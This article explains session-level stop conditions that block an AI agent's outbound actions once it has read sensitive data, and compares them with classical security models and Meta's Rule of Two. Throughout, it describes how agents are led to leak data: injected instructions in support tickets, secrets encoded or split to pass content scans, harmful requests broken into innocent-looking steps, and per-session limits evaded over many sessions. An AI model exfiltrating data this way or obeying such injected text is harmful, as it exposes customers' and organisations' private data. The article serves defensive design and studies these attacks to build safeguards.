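# Stopping an AI agent's outbound actions after it has accessed sensitive data

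## What a session-level stop condition is

A session-level stop condition is a security rule that blocks an AI agent from actions that could send information outside the organisation once the agent has read sensitive data. It is meant to prevent an agent from leaking data through a series of steps, each of which it has permission to take. For example, a support agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, so checking each action separately would not stop it from doing both. A stop condition makes permission to send depend on what the agent has already read. Designers of military time-sharing computers worked on rules of this kind from the late 1960s, and security researchers now adapt them to agents built on language models.

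### Agents, tool calls and sessions

In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) call agents "hybrid software systems" in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. An agent interacts with its environment through functions called tools, which the paper divides into two kinds. Retrieval tools fetch information, for example by running a search or reading a file. Execution tools change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A tool call is a single use of a tool. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the software around the model, which *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) calls the harness, runs the call and returns the result.

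*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) formally defines a run as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, each of which records a tool, its arguments and its result. It defines the agent's context at any step as all the earlier inputs, outputs and model reasoning. A customer record that the agent read at step 3 is therefore still available to the model at step 30, and it can appear in the arguments of any later tool call, whether copied, summarised or translated.

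A session is one continuous run of an agent. This context and the security system's record of what the agent has accessed persist throughout the session, and a new session begins with both empty.

Data exfiltration means getting data to someone who should not have it. Email is the obvious route, but in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes the possible routes as almost limitless, since a tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link to click can carry stolen information to an attacker. An "outbound action" is any action by which information can reach someone outside the permitted boundary, including all of these and a write to a shared place that outsiders can read.

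### One agent, two sessions

A hypothetical support agent can read tickets written by outsiders, query a database of 40,000 customers, send email and make web requests. In a good session, it reads one customer's record and emails that customer about their order. In a bad session, it exports 4,000 records and emails them to an outside address. Both sessions consist of a database query followed by an email, so a list of allowed tools can't block the bad session without also blocking the good one.

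The bad session could result from prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads works on the model as an instruction. For example, an outsider could file a ticket that includes an instruction to export the customer table and email it to a given address. Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, explains that it works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the ticket as one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by source. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, where a user coaxes a model into saying something that embarrasses its vendor. A company that confuses the two may conclude that prompt injection is the vendor's problem, even though the company's own customer data is at stake.

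Sensitive data can also leak without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to send a supplier last month's order totals might attach the full export. Kim and colleagues count leakage through unintended tool outputs among the dangers for any agent that handles personal data. An employee with access to the agent could also ask it to send the records to a private address. The survey calls this person a "user-level adversary", who instructs the agent directly and doesn't need to plant text in a ticket.

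A filter that looks for injected instructions would help only against the planted ticket. Willison is doubtful even there, because vendors advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. In all three cases (the planted ticket, the mistake and the dishonest employee), customer data enters the context and then the agent sends something out. A stop condition therefore blocks outbound actions once customer data is in the context.

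### Trigger, covered actions, response

A stop condition names a trigger, the outbound actions it covers, and what happens when the agent attempts one of them after the trigger. As a rule it reads:

> If the session has accessed data of class X, refuse outbound actions of class Y until a release.

The system refuses step *i* if an earlier step in the session accessed data of class X, the tool call at step *i* belongs to class Y, and no release covers the call. A release is an authorised decision that lets specified data leave after that access. Class X data sits in sensitive sources, which are files, databases, mailboxes or credential stores whose contents the organisation restricts.

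For the support agent, a first attempt might be to block email to outside addresses and all web requests once a session has read more than, say, 20 customer records, until a supervisor grants a release. In the bad session, the export exceeds the limit, so the system blocks the email. In the good session, the agent has read one record, so its email goes out. If reading even one customer record triggered the block, the good session would end in a false stop, which is a legitimate outbound action that the stop condition blocks. But the higher limit lets an attacker take up to 20 records per session without triggering the block.

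The response can be milder than refusal. *Silent Egress* (2026) lists three options for a related case, where data influenced by untrusted input reaches a sensitive tool: block the operation, require the user's explicit approval, or log the event for a later audit. A stop condition can use the same three, though logging alone hardly amounts to a stop, because the data has gone by the time anyone reads the log. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that intercepts each tool call and can either return an error telling the agent to rewrite without the protected data or ask the data's owner for consent. In one worked example, the agent responds to the error by filling in a shared page with a harmless entry instead of someone's diagnosis. FlowSeal uses a language model to compare the protected records with the outgoing message, whereas a plain stop condition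 checks only whether the session has read the records and the agent is now trying to send something.

A session-level stop condition requires two components outside the model: a session record and an enforcement point. The session record, which research papers usually call taint state, stores the most sensitive data accessed so far and the prohibitions attached to it. Every tool call must pass through the enforcement point, which can block it. A sentence in the agent's prompt, such as "do not send email after reading customer data", provides neither component, since injected text that redirects the model can also make it ignore the instruction. *Ring-0 by Default* tests whether command-line agents' boundaries are enforced by code or only by prompt text. The session record also distinguishes a stop condition from a per-call check, which evaluates each tool call without regard to earlier ones.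 *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which keeps policy and session state outside the agents, reports its strongest gains where the violation depended on session history.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of the session record is in ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system for classified work that ran on an IBM 360. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes how the system recorded, for each job, the highest classification of any file the job had opened, along with all the files' compartments (labels that restrict a subject such as cryptography to particular people). Weissman called this record the high-water mark, after the ring that bathwater leaves on a tub. A job that opened ten unclassified files and one secret file had a high-water mark of secret from then on, and any new file it created was automatically classified as secret.

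ADEPT-50 used the mark to label new files, but not to block writes to existing ones. Landwehr (1981) pointed out in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* that a program that secretly leaked data could therefore copy classified text into an existing unclassified file. He also saw a problem with a mark that never falls during a run, because it leads to overclassification. People then downgrade files routinely, which makes a wrong or dishonest downgrade harder to notice. Anyone who approves an agent's releases all day faces much the same problem.

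The refusal came with the Bell-LaPadula model, which Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to develop at the MITRE Corporation in *Secure Computer Systems*. Landwehr summarizes the model as "No read up" and "No write down": nobody reads above their clearance, and nobody moves information to a lower classification. The ban on writing down is called the *-property (pronounced "star-property"), and Bell (1974) gave the argument for it in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*. If a program can read a secret file and write to an unclassified one at the same time, it might put secret information into the unclassified file. The system's record of that file's level would then be wrong, and the system would have lost control of the situation. Because that is unacceptable, the system must refuse the combination, even without proof that the program copied anything. For the same reason, a stop condition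 can refuse an email without proof that it contains customer records.

In Bell's version of the rule, each program has a current level. It may read objects at or below that level, append to objects at or above it, and both read and write only at exactly that level. When a program asks to change its level, the system checks the request against the objects the program has open at that moment. That check is not enough for an agent, because the text it has read stays in its context after the tool call ends. A stop condition therefore has to refuse writes to lower levels, as the *-property does, and keep track of the highest level the agent has read, as the high-water mark does.

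Bell also exempted trusted subjects from the *-property. These were programs that someone had shown would not mix information of different levels. The exemption is an early analogue of release, but it is hard to see how anyone could show this of a language model that reads outsiders' tickets. Without trusted subjects, the security model was very strict, and Landwehr judged that its main problems came from forbidding many operations that were in fact secure.

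Financial firms supplied a third version, in which permission depends on access history from the start. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, by Brewer and Nash (1989), formalised the rule that a market analyst must not hold inside information on two competitors. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's, she may still open a bank's, but the system denies her Oil Company B's. The system applies the rule using a table of who has accessed what. A further rule covers writing, because an analyst could otherwise copy Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash argued that Bell-LaPadula cannot represent their policy faithfully because it can express either the analyst's free choice or the mandatory wall, but not both. Unlike a stop condition, which limits what an agent may send, their policy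 mostly limits what a person may read next.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing in agents, describes recent defences, including the systems CaMeL and Fides, as extensions of classical information-flow control. Much of this work guards against untrusted text reaching powerful tools, whereas a stop condition guards against sensitive data leaving. The word "source" can therefore mislead. In *Ghost in the Agent* it means a tool whose result may contain text that an attacker controls, but for a stop condition it means a place where the agent reads sensitive data.

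### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known name for this danger is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison coined in June 2025. It means the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data. An agent with all three is vulnerable to an attacker who can get text in front of it. Willison's example is a single tool that supplied all three, an integration for the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read public issues, which anyone may file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed changes.

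The remedy is to remove one of the three, and Willison thinks outbound access is by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outbound network requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, reports that injected text can still affect the answers and that the mode targets only the last stage of the theft. Lockdown Mode applies whether or not the session has accessed anything private.

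Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October of that year, turns the trifecta into a limit for developers. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can take in untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems;
- **C:** it can communicate externally or change state.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two limits an agent to two of three capabilities within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. The limit applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If a task needs all three without a new session, which Meta equates with a fresh context window, the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

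Meta's text also allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session. An agent can start with A and C, browsing the internet, and then make a "one-way switch" to B by disabling communication when it accesses internal systems. A stop condition is this switch written as an enforceable rule. After the support agent reads a ticket, it may still look up a courier's service notices on the web. When it opens customer records, the trigger fires and the enforcement point blocks web requests and outside email. The human approval that Meta asks for happens at the release, when the session would otherwise have all three properties.

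The two rules differ in sessions where the agent has read no untrusted text. Meta's framework allows B and C together in such sessions, and gives the example of a coding agent that works on production systems while filters keep untrusted material out of its context. A stop condition that acts on data access alone would still cut off that agent's outbound communication. The stricter rule helps when filters miss something, and in cases like the mistaken attachment and the dishonest employee, where there is no hostile text to filter. Meta warns that satisfying the Rule of Two is not enough to protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The drawback of the stricter rule is that it also blocks outbound actions in some sessions where no outsider could have interfered. A designer who finds this too restrictive can make the trigger require both sensitive data and untrusted text, but would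 lose the protection against mistakes and insiders.

In other respects a stop condition is less strict than the Rule of Two. Property C includes changing state, so Meta's limit also applies to an agent that deletes 4,000 records, while a rule about outbound actions allows the deletion. A trigger set at 20 records is looser still. When the good session starts from a ticket, it combines untrusted text, private data and an outgoing email. Under Meta's wording that session needs supervision, but the stop condition allows the email. An attacker could use this gap to extract a single customer's record. Closing it requires setting the trigger at the first record and finding another way to let ordinary replies reach the customers they concern.

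## How a leak passes when every step is allowed

In the bad session, the agent reads a ticket, exports 4,000 customer records, reformats them, and emails the result to an outside address. Suppose the company has three common safeguards. An access permission determines which tools and data the agent may use. A destination allowlist lists the addresses and websites it may send data to. A content scan searches text for personal data or injected instructions. All three are per-call checks, and each can approve every step.

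| Step | Access permission | Destination allowlist | Content scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Reading tickets is the agent's job | Nothing leaves | An ordinary complaint with a name and order number |
| Export 4,000 records | The agent may query any customer | The query goes to the company's own database | Personal data, where it belongs |
| Reformat the records | No tool call to check | No tool call to check | No tool call to check |
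| Send the email | The agent may send email | The address is at a mail provider that customers use | Text that matches no pattern, or too little personal data to raise an alarm |

The permission check has to allow the first call, because a support agent needs to read tickets. The content scan has a real chance of catching an instruction that an outsider planted in the ticket. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a language model the sole task of spotting web pages that tell an agent to disclose a secret. It flagged the attack in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. They call this an upper bound, because their prompt described the attack the model had to find.

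The agent must be able to look up any customer, so its database account can read all 40,000 records. A limit on rows per query would stop the export, but the agent could fetch the same 4,000 records in 200 queries of 20. The scan would find thousands of names and addresses in the results, but a customer database normally contains these, so an alarm on every such result would go off all day.

The agent then puts the records into another form, such as a summary or a translation. If the model does this itself, it makes no tool call, so none of the three checks runs.

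The email is the last chance to stop the leak. Customers write from addresses at public mail providers, so an allowlist that lets the agent answer them has to include those providers, and an attacker can open an account at one. A stricter list could hold only the addresses in the customer database, but an attacker who has placed an order is on that list too. The content scan would probably catch 4,000 records in plain text, but it can't block every email that contains personal data, because the email in the good session contains a customer's name and order details. The leak gets through if the agent converts the records into a form the scan doesn't recognise or sends them a few at a time.

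### Safe calls, unsafe session

A per-call check approves a session when it approves every call in it. A company may want to allow two harmless sessions. In one, the agent exports 4,000 records and saves them in an internal report. In the other, it looks up one customer and sends a reply. A check that allows both sessions must approve the export and the reply, so it will also approve a session in which the agent exports the records and then sends an email that the scan can't distinguish from an ordinary reply. Without looking at history, the check could block that session only by refusing all exports or all such emails, which would also block one of the harmless sessions.

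The order of the calls also matters. An agent that emails a customer and then exports the records has leaked nothing, but if it exports the records first, the email can leak them. A per-call check returns the same result for both orders because it evaluates each call separately, and the violation depends on a send following a read.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) makes the same point with a file reader and a web client. It also shows that checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. Comparing each call only with the one before it would also miss the leak if the agent did harmless work between the export and the email.

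### Data in a form that the scan misses

Rahman and Kim measured how easily changing a secret's form gets it past a scan. Their agent held a fake secret, read a web page that an attacker controlled, and had a tool for posting data to a website. The tool only recorded what the model tried to send. At first the only safeguards were the model's own caution and a written policy against disclosure. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten plainly worded attacks. When the page presented the secret as a routine technical field, two of the wordings succeeded in every trial.

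Rahman and Kim then added a guard in code that blocked posts to untrusted sites if they contained the secret. The attacker's page now asked for the secret in one of six forms, including plain text. GPT-4o leaked it in 56.7% of trials without the guard and 50.0% with it, because the guard stopped only the plain text. A second guard reversed the known alterations before searching for the secret, and leaks in those six forms fell to zero. But they had held back three more alterations, and one of these got past the second guard in every trial, which is enough for an attacker. The other two produced no leaks even without a guard, so the reported average of 33.3% is a poor guide to how often a new alteration would work.

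This guard searched for a single known string that never needed to be sent. Scanning for customer data is harder because the scan must recognise names, addresses and orders in any wording and still let them through to the right customer.

An allowlist that ignored the content necessarily stopped every attack, because it permitted traffic only to the trusted site. Rahman and Kim recommend this approach where an organisation can list all legitimate destinations in advance, and they acknowledge that it blocks legitimate traffic to any other site. It suits an agent that connects to two internal services much better than one that writes to customers.

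### Many small sends

An attacker can also split unaltered data across several messages. *Silent Egress*, a study by researchers at eBay, tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers asked it to summarise a web page containing instructions to send a secret from the model's context to a server they controlled. They ran 480 trials, half with the secret in one request and half with it split across four. Requests reached the server in 423 trials. In 95% of the successful attacks, the model's final answer looked harmless, so a scan of its answers would have missed them.

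Sensitive data appeared in the first outbound request in 96.7% of the undivided trials but only 26.3% of the divided ones, which is the main result. The researchers take this as a sign that divided leaks are harder to detect, but the measure is a poor guide to detection. By their definition even a fragment counts as sensitive data, so some of the drop may come from trials in which the model sent nothing useful. They also report 15.8% for the first three requests together, which is impossible under that definition because any trial that counts for the first request must also count for the first three.

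Splitting the secret into four fragments made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the configurations, requests reached the server in about 77% of trials when the secret was split, compared with 99% when it was sent whole. The researchers define a measure for the delivery of all four fragments but report no result for it.

The study tested its two content filters only on undivided sends, in 30 trials per filter, and no leak got through. One filter looked for random-looking strings. The model never tried to send anything under that filter, so the trials don't show whether the filter would have caught a leak. It also ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it would have missed the four-character fragments in the study's worked example. It is therefore plausible that divided leaks get past simple data-loss tools, but the experiment did not test this.

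Rahman and Kim didn't test leaks split across several actions either. Their agent made one decision per trial, so the guard checked only one action and was never tested against an agent that tried again after a refusal. They acknowledge this, and describe splitting a secret across several calls as a likely way to defeat the guard.

Sending a file in small pieces gets it past a scan because each piece contains too little for the scan to recognise. A stop condition triggered by the export blocks the first piece, just as it would block the whole file, because the export has already happened.

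### A request split into harmless-looking tasks

Someone who can instruct the agent directly, such as the dishonest employee, can split up the request instead of the data. Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 test cases of this kind in *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining). In one, the user asks the agent to compress an important document, then delete the original as a duplicate, then delete all compressed files. Each request seems routine, but together they leave no copy of the document.

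To build a test case, a language model planned a chain of two to six tool calls, with only the last one harmful. A second component ran the chain in a simulated environment and repaired any call that failed. The researchers then wrote the earlier exchanges into the conversation history as if they had already happened. An attacking model had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the attack succeeded.

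Schneider and colleagues cite three results from this study: less than 2% harmfulness per prompt, over 90% success on eight models, and a best defence that reduced success by 28.8%. All three need some qualification:

- **Harmfulness.** The judge rated fewer than 2% of the attack prompts as harmful. The figure is a share of prompts, not a degree of harm in each one.
- **Success.** The average after three turns was 91.2%. Seven of the eight models exceeded 90%, while Magistral-Small reached 77.8%, partly because it was sometimes unable to complete the task.
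- **Defence.** The cut was 28.8 percentage points, for GPT-4.1 on the first turn only. An instruction to weigh harms against benefits lowered success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it was back at 86.7%. The best third-turn result, 78.1%, came from ToolShield, which gives the agent guidelines drawn from earlier attacks.

The success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues made a single request for the harmful last step, without the earlier exchanges. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. Much of the danger therefore came from the models doing harmful things when asked, and splitting the request added about 22 percentage points. In a smaller test on live file and browser tools, where the attacker knew only the tools' descriptions, the full method succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases.

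This evidence bears only indirectly on stop conditions. Li and colleagues tested whether models refuse, and all their defences were text in the agent's prompt. They did not test permissions, allowlists or a session record. Many of their cases are not leaks, and a rule about outbound actions would not have prevented the document's deletion. They also mention MAGE, a monitor that stores safety-relevant context over a whole run, which greatly reduced the success of their attacks in replays. Those replays were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the monitor.

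None of the eight models is newer than June 2025. The closest evidence on later models comes from *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which tested a computer-use agent running on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its tasks come from a benchmark of harm that builds up over several steps, each of which can look acceptable alone. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that about 74% of the GPT-5.5 runs, 71% of the Claude runs and 93% of the Gemini runs counted as unsafe. These rates aren't comparable with those in STAC, because the tasks cover many harms besides leaks and the test set's name, AgentHazard-Strongest, suggests that they were chosen for difficulty. Still, the rates make it unlikely that newer models no longer have the problem.

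Feng and colleagues focused mainly on guard models, which are language models that label behaviour as safe or unsafe. Seven existing guard models recognised an average of 20% of the unsafe GPT-5.5 runs, although the two best recognised about 60%. Three that the researchers trained on complete runs recognised 91%. Giving a guard model the whole history evidently isn't enough if it was trained only to judge single prompts and answers.

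### How often this happens in practice

The success rates in these experiments measure how often attacks work under conditions the researchers chose, not how often real sessions end in a leak. Li and colleagues point to one real precedent, an espionage campaign reported by Anthropic in which the attackers broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for an AI system. This shows that people use the method, but not how often. A deployed product may also have protections that the model alone lacks. When Rahman and Kim tried their reworded attacks on the ChatGPT product, all 48 valid trials failed, and they couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible.

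*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) has the widest sample of real software, but it covers flaws rather than incidents. The study tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them, all running on GPT-5.1. It used fuzzing, which means trying many altered inputs until one makes a program misbehave. The system first looked for tools that perform risky operations, such as running a command. It then worked out which other tools could feed data to them, and wrote prompts that led the agent along that path. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Exploiting 302 of them required several tools. Schneider and colleagues cite these figures correctly.

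The 302 flaws are good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses vulnerabilities. But Wu and colleagues designed their system to look for chains of tools, so the results don't show that 83% of all agent vulnerabilities involve several tools. When they removed the component that finds chains, the system confirmed only 63 vulnerabilities. In each of the 302, an attacker's text reaches a powerful tool and makes it, for example, run a command or alter a database query. In the bad session, data instead moves from a sensitive source to an outsider. A stop condition that acts on sensitive reads would therefore not prevent attacks on many of the 302 flaws.

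Ordinary data-loss tools watch email, devices and cloud services for sensitive data on its way out. In October 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, published a survey of more than 433 IT professionals. According to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, the survey found that these tools blocked only 16% of reported detections before the data left, and that just over a third of incidents were discovered afterwards. The survey was a joint project with Jazz, which sells a data-loss product and benefits if existing ones seem to fail. The 16% also covers only leaks that the tools detected, not those they missed.

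The survey covers data-loss tools in general, and the article gives no separate figure for agents. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of how often employees had sent sensitive data to AI tools, which suggests why nobody has a good estimate. Most of the organisations surveyed would have trouble counting the leaks their own staff cause by hand, and an agent's leaks are harder to count when the agent had permission to take every step in the log.

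## Choosing what triggers the stop

The trigger has to stop a harmful session before the agent sends data out, without interrupting legitimate sessions. A designer can base it on the data's source, the owner's label, the results of a content scan, the amount of data the agent has read, or a model's assessment of the whole session. A single session may need several of these triggers, because a rule that suits a customer database is wrong for a password store.

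### Any read from a named source

The simplest trigger is the agent's first read from any source on a list of sensitive sources, such as the customer database, the credential store and the finance mailbox. The result is the same every time, and no wording in a ticket can change it. This works well for sources the agent rarely needs, but not for the customer database, where it would wrongly stop the good session.

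A list of sources also goes out of date. If an analyst copies the customer table into an unlisted reports folder, an agent that reads the copy doesn't set off the trigger. Listing tools instead of sources is worse, because one tool can open data of very different sensitivity. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a file reader with clearance for confidential data, which might open only public documents in one session and a more restricted file in another.

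The trigger should also depend on what a tool returns, since a harmless request can bring back sensitive data. ChatGPT's workspace agents reach services such as email through connectors, and builders can limit the requests an agent sends through them. OpenAI warns that these limits don't filter the results. For example, a builder can stop an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a permitted search may still return an email that contains that word.

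### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label records how restricted a resource's contents are. Schneider and colleagues use four levels (Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted) and a separate flag that prohibits sending the data outside. When an agent opens a resource, their system looks up the resource's label in a catalogue. A trigger set at "Confidential or above" covers every resource labelled Confidential or Restricted, so a new table can be covered by labelling it, without writing a new rule.

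During a session, their checks on outbound calls depend on the flag. In one scenario, an agent queries salary data that is Confidential and flagged. The query succeeds, but the system blocks a later upload to the cloud. If the owner had forgotten the flag, the query would still have raised the session's level, but the higher level alone would not have blocked the upload. Another check runs before the session starts and rejects any set of tools that combines Confidential data with outbound access. If the company classed its customer database as Confidential, this check would prevent the support agent from starting.

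Schneider and colleagues divide the work of writing these labels and keeping them current. A central security team defines the levels and sets minimum classifications, and each tool's developers write the policy for their tool. The developers know best what data the tool accesses, but they want it to run without obstruction and tend towards permissive settings, so someone else sets the minimums and does the audit. For the support agent, the team that runs the customer database would label its tables, and the security team would set the lowest label that any table of personal data may have.

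Companies also connect agents to tools that other companies run. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) says that manual labels are costly, can be inconsistent, and may not be trustworthy when they come from another company's tool. It proposes that tool servers attach a confidentiality label to their results, so that the agent's side can block private data from reaching a tool that writes externally. A company can probably trust labels from its own servers. On an open market it would need trusted vendors or some form of certification, since a dishonest server could label anything public. These labels also have no settled format. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting agents to tools, still listed a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations as a draft in March. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the proposal after finding gaps while using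 the protocol in production.

A language model could do the labelling with less human effort. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) explores this by giving a model each tool's description and asking for the tool's labels. In one example from the model's instructions, a tool that reads a note is labelled low sensitivity and "general" privacy. But a note can contain a password, which the tool's description would not reveal. An attacker who controls the tool server can also rewrite the description. For that reason, Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, ranks tool descriptions as the least trustworthy input an agent receives, below even untrusted results. Model-written labels are a reasonable first draft for a person to check.

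### Joined and copied data

When an agent combines data from several places, the usual rule gives the result the highest label among its sources. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, does this whenever it merges data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the rule as a conservative over-approximation, because the result may contain nothing from the most sensitive source. A count of last month's orders, for example, would have the same label as the customer table behind it. Over a long run, this leads to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, where every piece of data has every label and tracking loses its purpose. The paper suggests softer labels that estimate how much an output reveals about the original data. A stop condition would then need a cut-off on that estimate, which has the same problem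 as any other threshold.

Giving combined data the highest label among its sources can also be too lax, because that label doesn't reflect risks that arise from combining them. Suppose one table lists customers' names and numbers, another lists complaints about medical products by customer number, and both are labelled Internal. The joined table shows who has complained about which medical product, but it is still labelled Internal. The data's owner has to label the combination separately, or the database has to refuse the join.

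Copies of sensitive data need labels too. If an agent saves 4,000 records in an internal file and a later session emails the file, the trigger fires only if the file kept its label. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that work across many queries, stores a label with each saved item and applies it again when a later query retrieves the item. ADEPT-50 did much the same with new files.

### Data without a label

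Treating unlabelled data as public keeps the agent useful when a company first introduces labels and most of its data has none. But a new table of customer addresses without a label can then leak, and nobody will notice until someone checks. If the company treats unlabelled data as sensitive, the agent's next reply fails, a member of staff complains, and the table gets its label. Writing about errors in general, Schneider and colleagues similarly argue that a company can find and correct a wrongly blocked chain of tools but can't take back a leak. Even so, they start a session at Public when the classification of its input is unknown.

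The cautious default disrupts more work when less of the data has labels. If nine tables in ten have none, nearly every session stops, and the company will probably switch the rule off. The default also makes little sense for some material, such as a courier's public web page. The company will never label that page, and reading it should not stop the agent from replying to a customer.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks results from unlabelled tools as Unknown and lets the agent keep working with them. The system tries to resolve the label only when the agent attempts something that depends on it, such as a send to an outsider. A company-approved converter may then assign a real label, but not one more permissive than a limit the company set in advance. If no converter applies, or the conversion fails, the system refuses the call. This avoids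 restricting sessions that never send anything out, and it is as safe as treating unknown data as sensitive, provided the converters are right.

### Sensitive content in a result

A scan of each tool result can catch sensitive data that the labels miss, such as a card number in a folder labelled Public. Unlike the scans of outgoing text that Rahman and Kim defeated with altered secrets, it checks data as it first enters the session, before the agent can translate, encode or split it.

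The scan still has to recognise the data. Chinaei's system looks for known credential formats, including cloud access keys, GitHub tokens and private keys, although it searches the arguments of calls rather than their results. A scan for known formats would miss a password made of three ordinary words, while a scan for personal data would fire on almost every ticket. Content detection therefore suits distinctive data that should not appear in a support session. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system that labels the steps of agents working together, has separate labels for reading sensitive data and for accessing credentials, so a designer could set a stricter trigger for credentials.

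### Counting what the agent has read

The clearest difference between the good and bad sessions is the number of records, one compared with 4,000. A count is easy to explain and takes little compute to check, but the result depends on what is counted.

Volume limits in business software most commonly apply to each call. Salesforce's *Get Started with Transaction Security* describes a policy that blocks an export when a user processes more than 1,000 rows. An agent could get around it by splitting a larger export into queries of 1,000 rows or fewer. In another example, Salesforce sets the limit at 10 rows and exempts users whose profile name contains "Data Steward". An agent that runs under a data steward's account would inherit the exemption.

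A cumulative count over the session catches an agent that spreads its reads over many calls. With a limit of 100 records, the trigger fires on the 101st, whether the agent fetched the records all at once or one at a time. The unit counted still matters. In Microsoft's example for its Purview insider-risk product, the risk score rises at 10, 20 and 30 events a day. If each file download counts as one event, an agent can take all 4,000 records in a single event. Counting rows is better than counting events but can also mislead, because one customer with 60 orders may fill 60 rows, while one row can hold thousands of email addresses.

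For customer data, the number of distinct people whose records the agent has read tracks the harm most closely. Rereading a record or reading one person's long order history doesn't raise the count, and even a very low limit separates the two sessions, since the good session concerns one person. However, the count works only if every result identifies the people in it. If the agent can run a query that returns email addresses without customer numbers, the count may stay at zero, so the database tool would need to attach the numbers itself, outside the agent's control.

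Chinaei gives a published set of fixed limits, in a paper mainly about leakage through refusals. The system denies any text argument longer than 10,000 characters, as a defence against bulk theft, and any tool after its 100th call in a session. It also restricts optional text fields to 50 characters and fields with names such as "comment" to 100. These limits apply to what the agent passes to a tool. A query that fetches the whole customer table is only a few words long, so the character limit does nothing about the export. It limits the email that follows:

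> 10,000 characters × 100 calls = 1,000,000 characters per session

This is the allowance for one text field of one tool. If a customer's details take 100 characters and the email's body is a required field, each email can carry the details of 100 customers. The bad session's 4,000 records fit into 40 emails, well under the limit, and all 40,000 customers' records fit into 400 emails, or four sessions. A web-request tool has its own limit of 100 calls, so using both tools would reduce this to two sessions. Other parts of the system might stop the emails, but these limits would not. The paper doesn't show how well the limits work, because both versions it compared had the same limits and differed only in how they tracked where data came from.

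### Totals across sessions

Each new session starts the count again from zero. With a limit of 100 records per session, an attacker can take 100 records, let the session end and begin again:

> 40,000 customers ÷ 100 records per session = 400 sessions

The trigger never fires because each session stays under the limit. The support agent starts work when a ticket arrives, so an outsider may need to file only 400 tickets to start 400 sessions. Lowering the limit to 10 raises that to 4,000 tickets, which a script can still file. A per-session limit therefore also needs a running total across sessions.

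The daily total has to be high enough for ordinary work. Suppose the agent reads the records of 800 customers on a typical day and the company sets the total at 1,000. An attacker who uses only the remaining 200 needs 200 days to take all 40,000 customers' records, but on a day without tickets the attacker can use the whole 1,000. The total slows the theft and gives staff time to notice it, but doesn't prevent it.

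The company must also decide whether to keep a separate total for each ticket sender or one total for the agent. An attacker can evade separate totals by writing from many addresses. A single total is harder to evade, but an attacker can deliberately use it up and halt replies to everyone. Adding a smaller limit for each sender makes the agent's total harder to exhaust.

Microsoft's product adds up each user's activity over 30 days that could take data outside the organisation, then compares the total with the norms for the organisation and for similar staff. A salesperson who writes to outsiders all day therefore doesn't stand out among other salespeople. The product can also recommend thresholds based on the previous ten days of real activity, which is a better basis than a round number. Microsoft says its template for agents watches for access to sensitive files, sharing outside the organisation,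 and activity above the agent's usual level for the day. According to Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies*, these policies only detect such activity until the customer turns on a separate enforcement feature. If a limit follows recent activity, an attacker can gradually raise it by taking slightly more data each week.

### Why one password defeats a threshold

Volume is a poor measure for credentials. If the trigger allows a session to read even one record, the agent can read the database password and email it. A limit in bytes would have to be below 12 bytes to catch a 12-character password, and the trigger would then fire on almost every customer's name and address.

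With the password and a way to reach the database, the attacker can also copy the records of all 40,000 customers without using the agent again, so counting the agent's reads won't detect the theft. The stop therefore has to take effect the first time the agent reads a credential, which requires a trigger based on source or label rather than a count.

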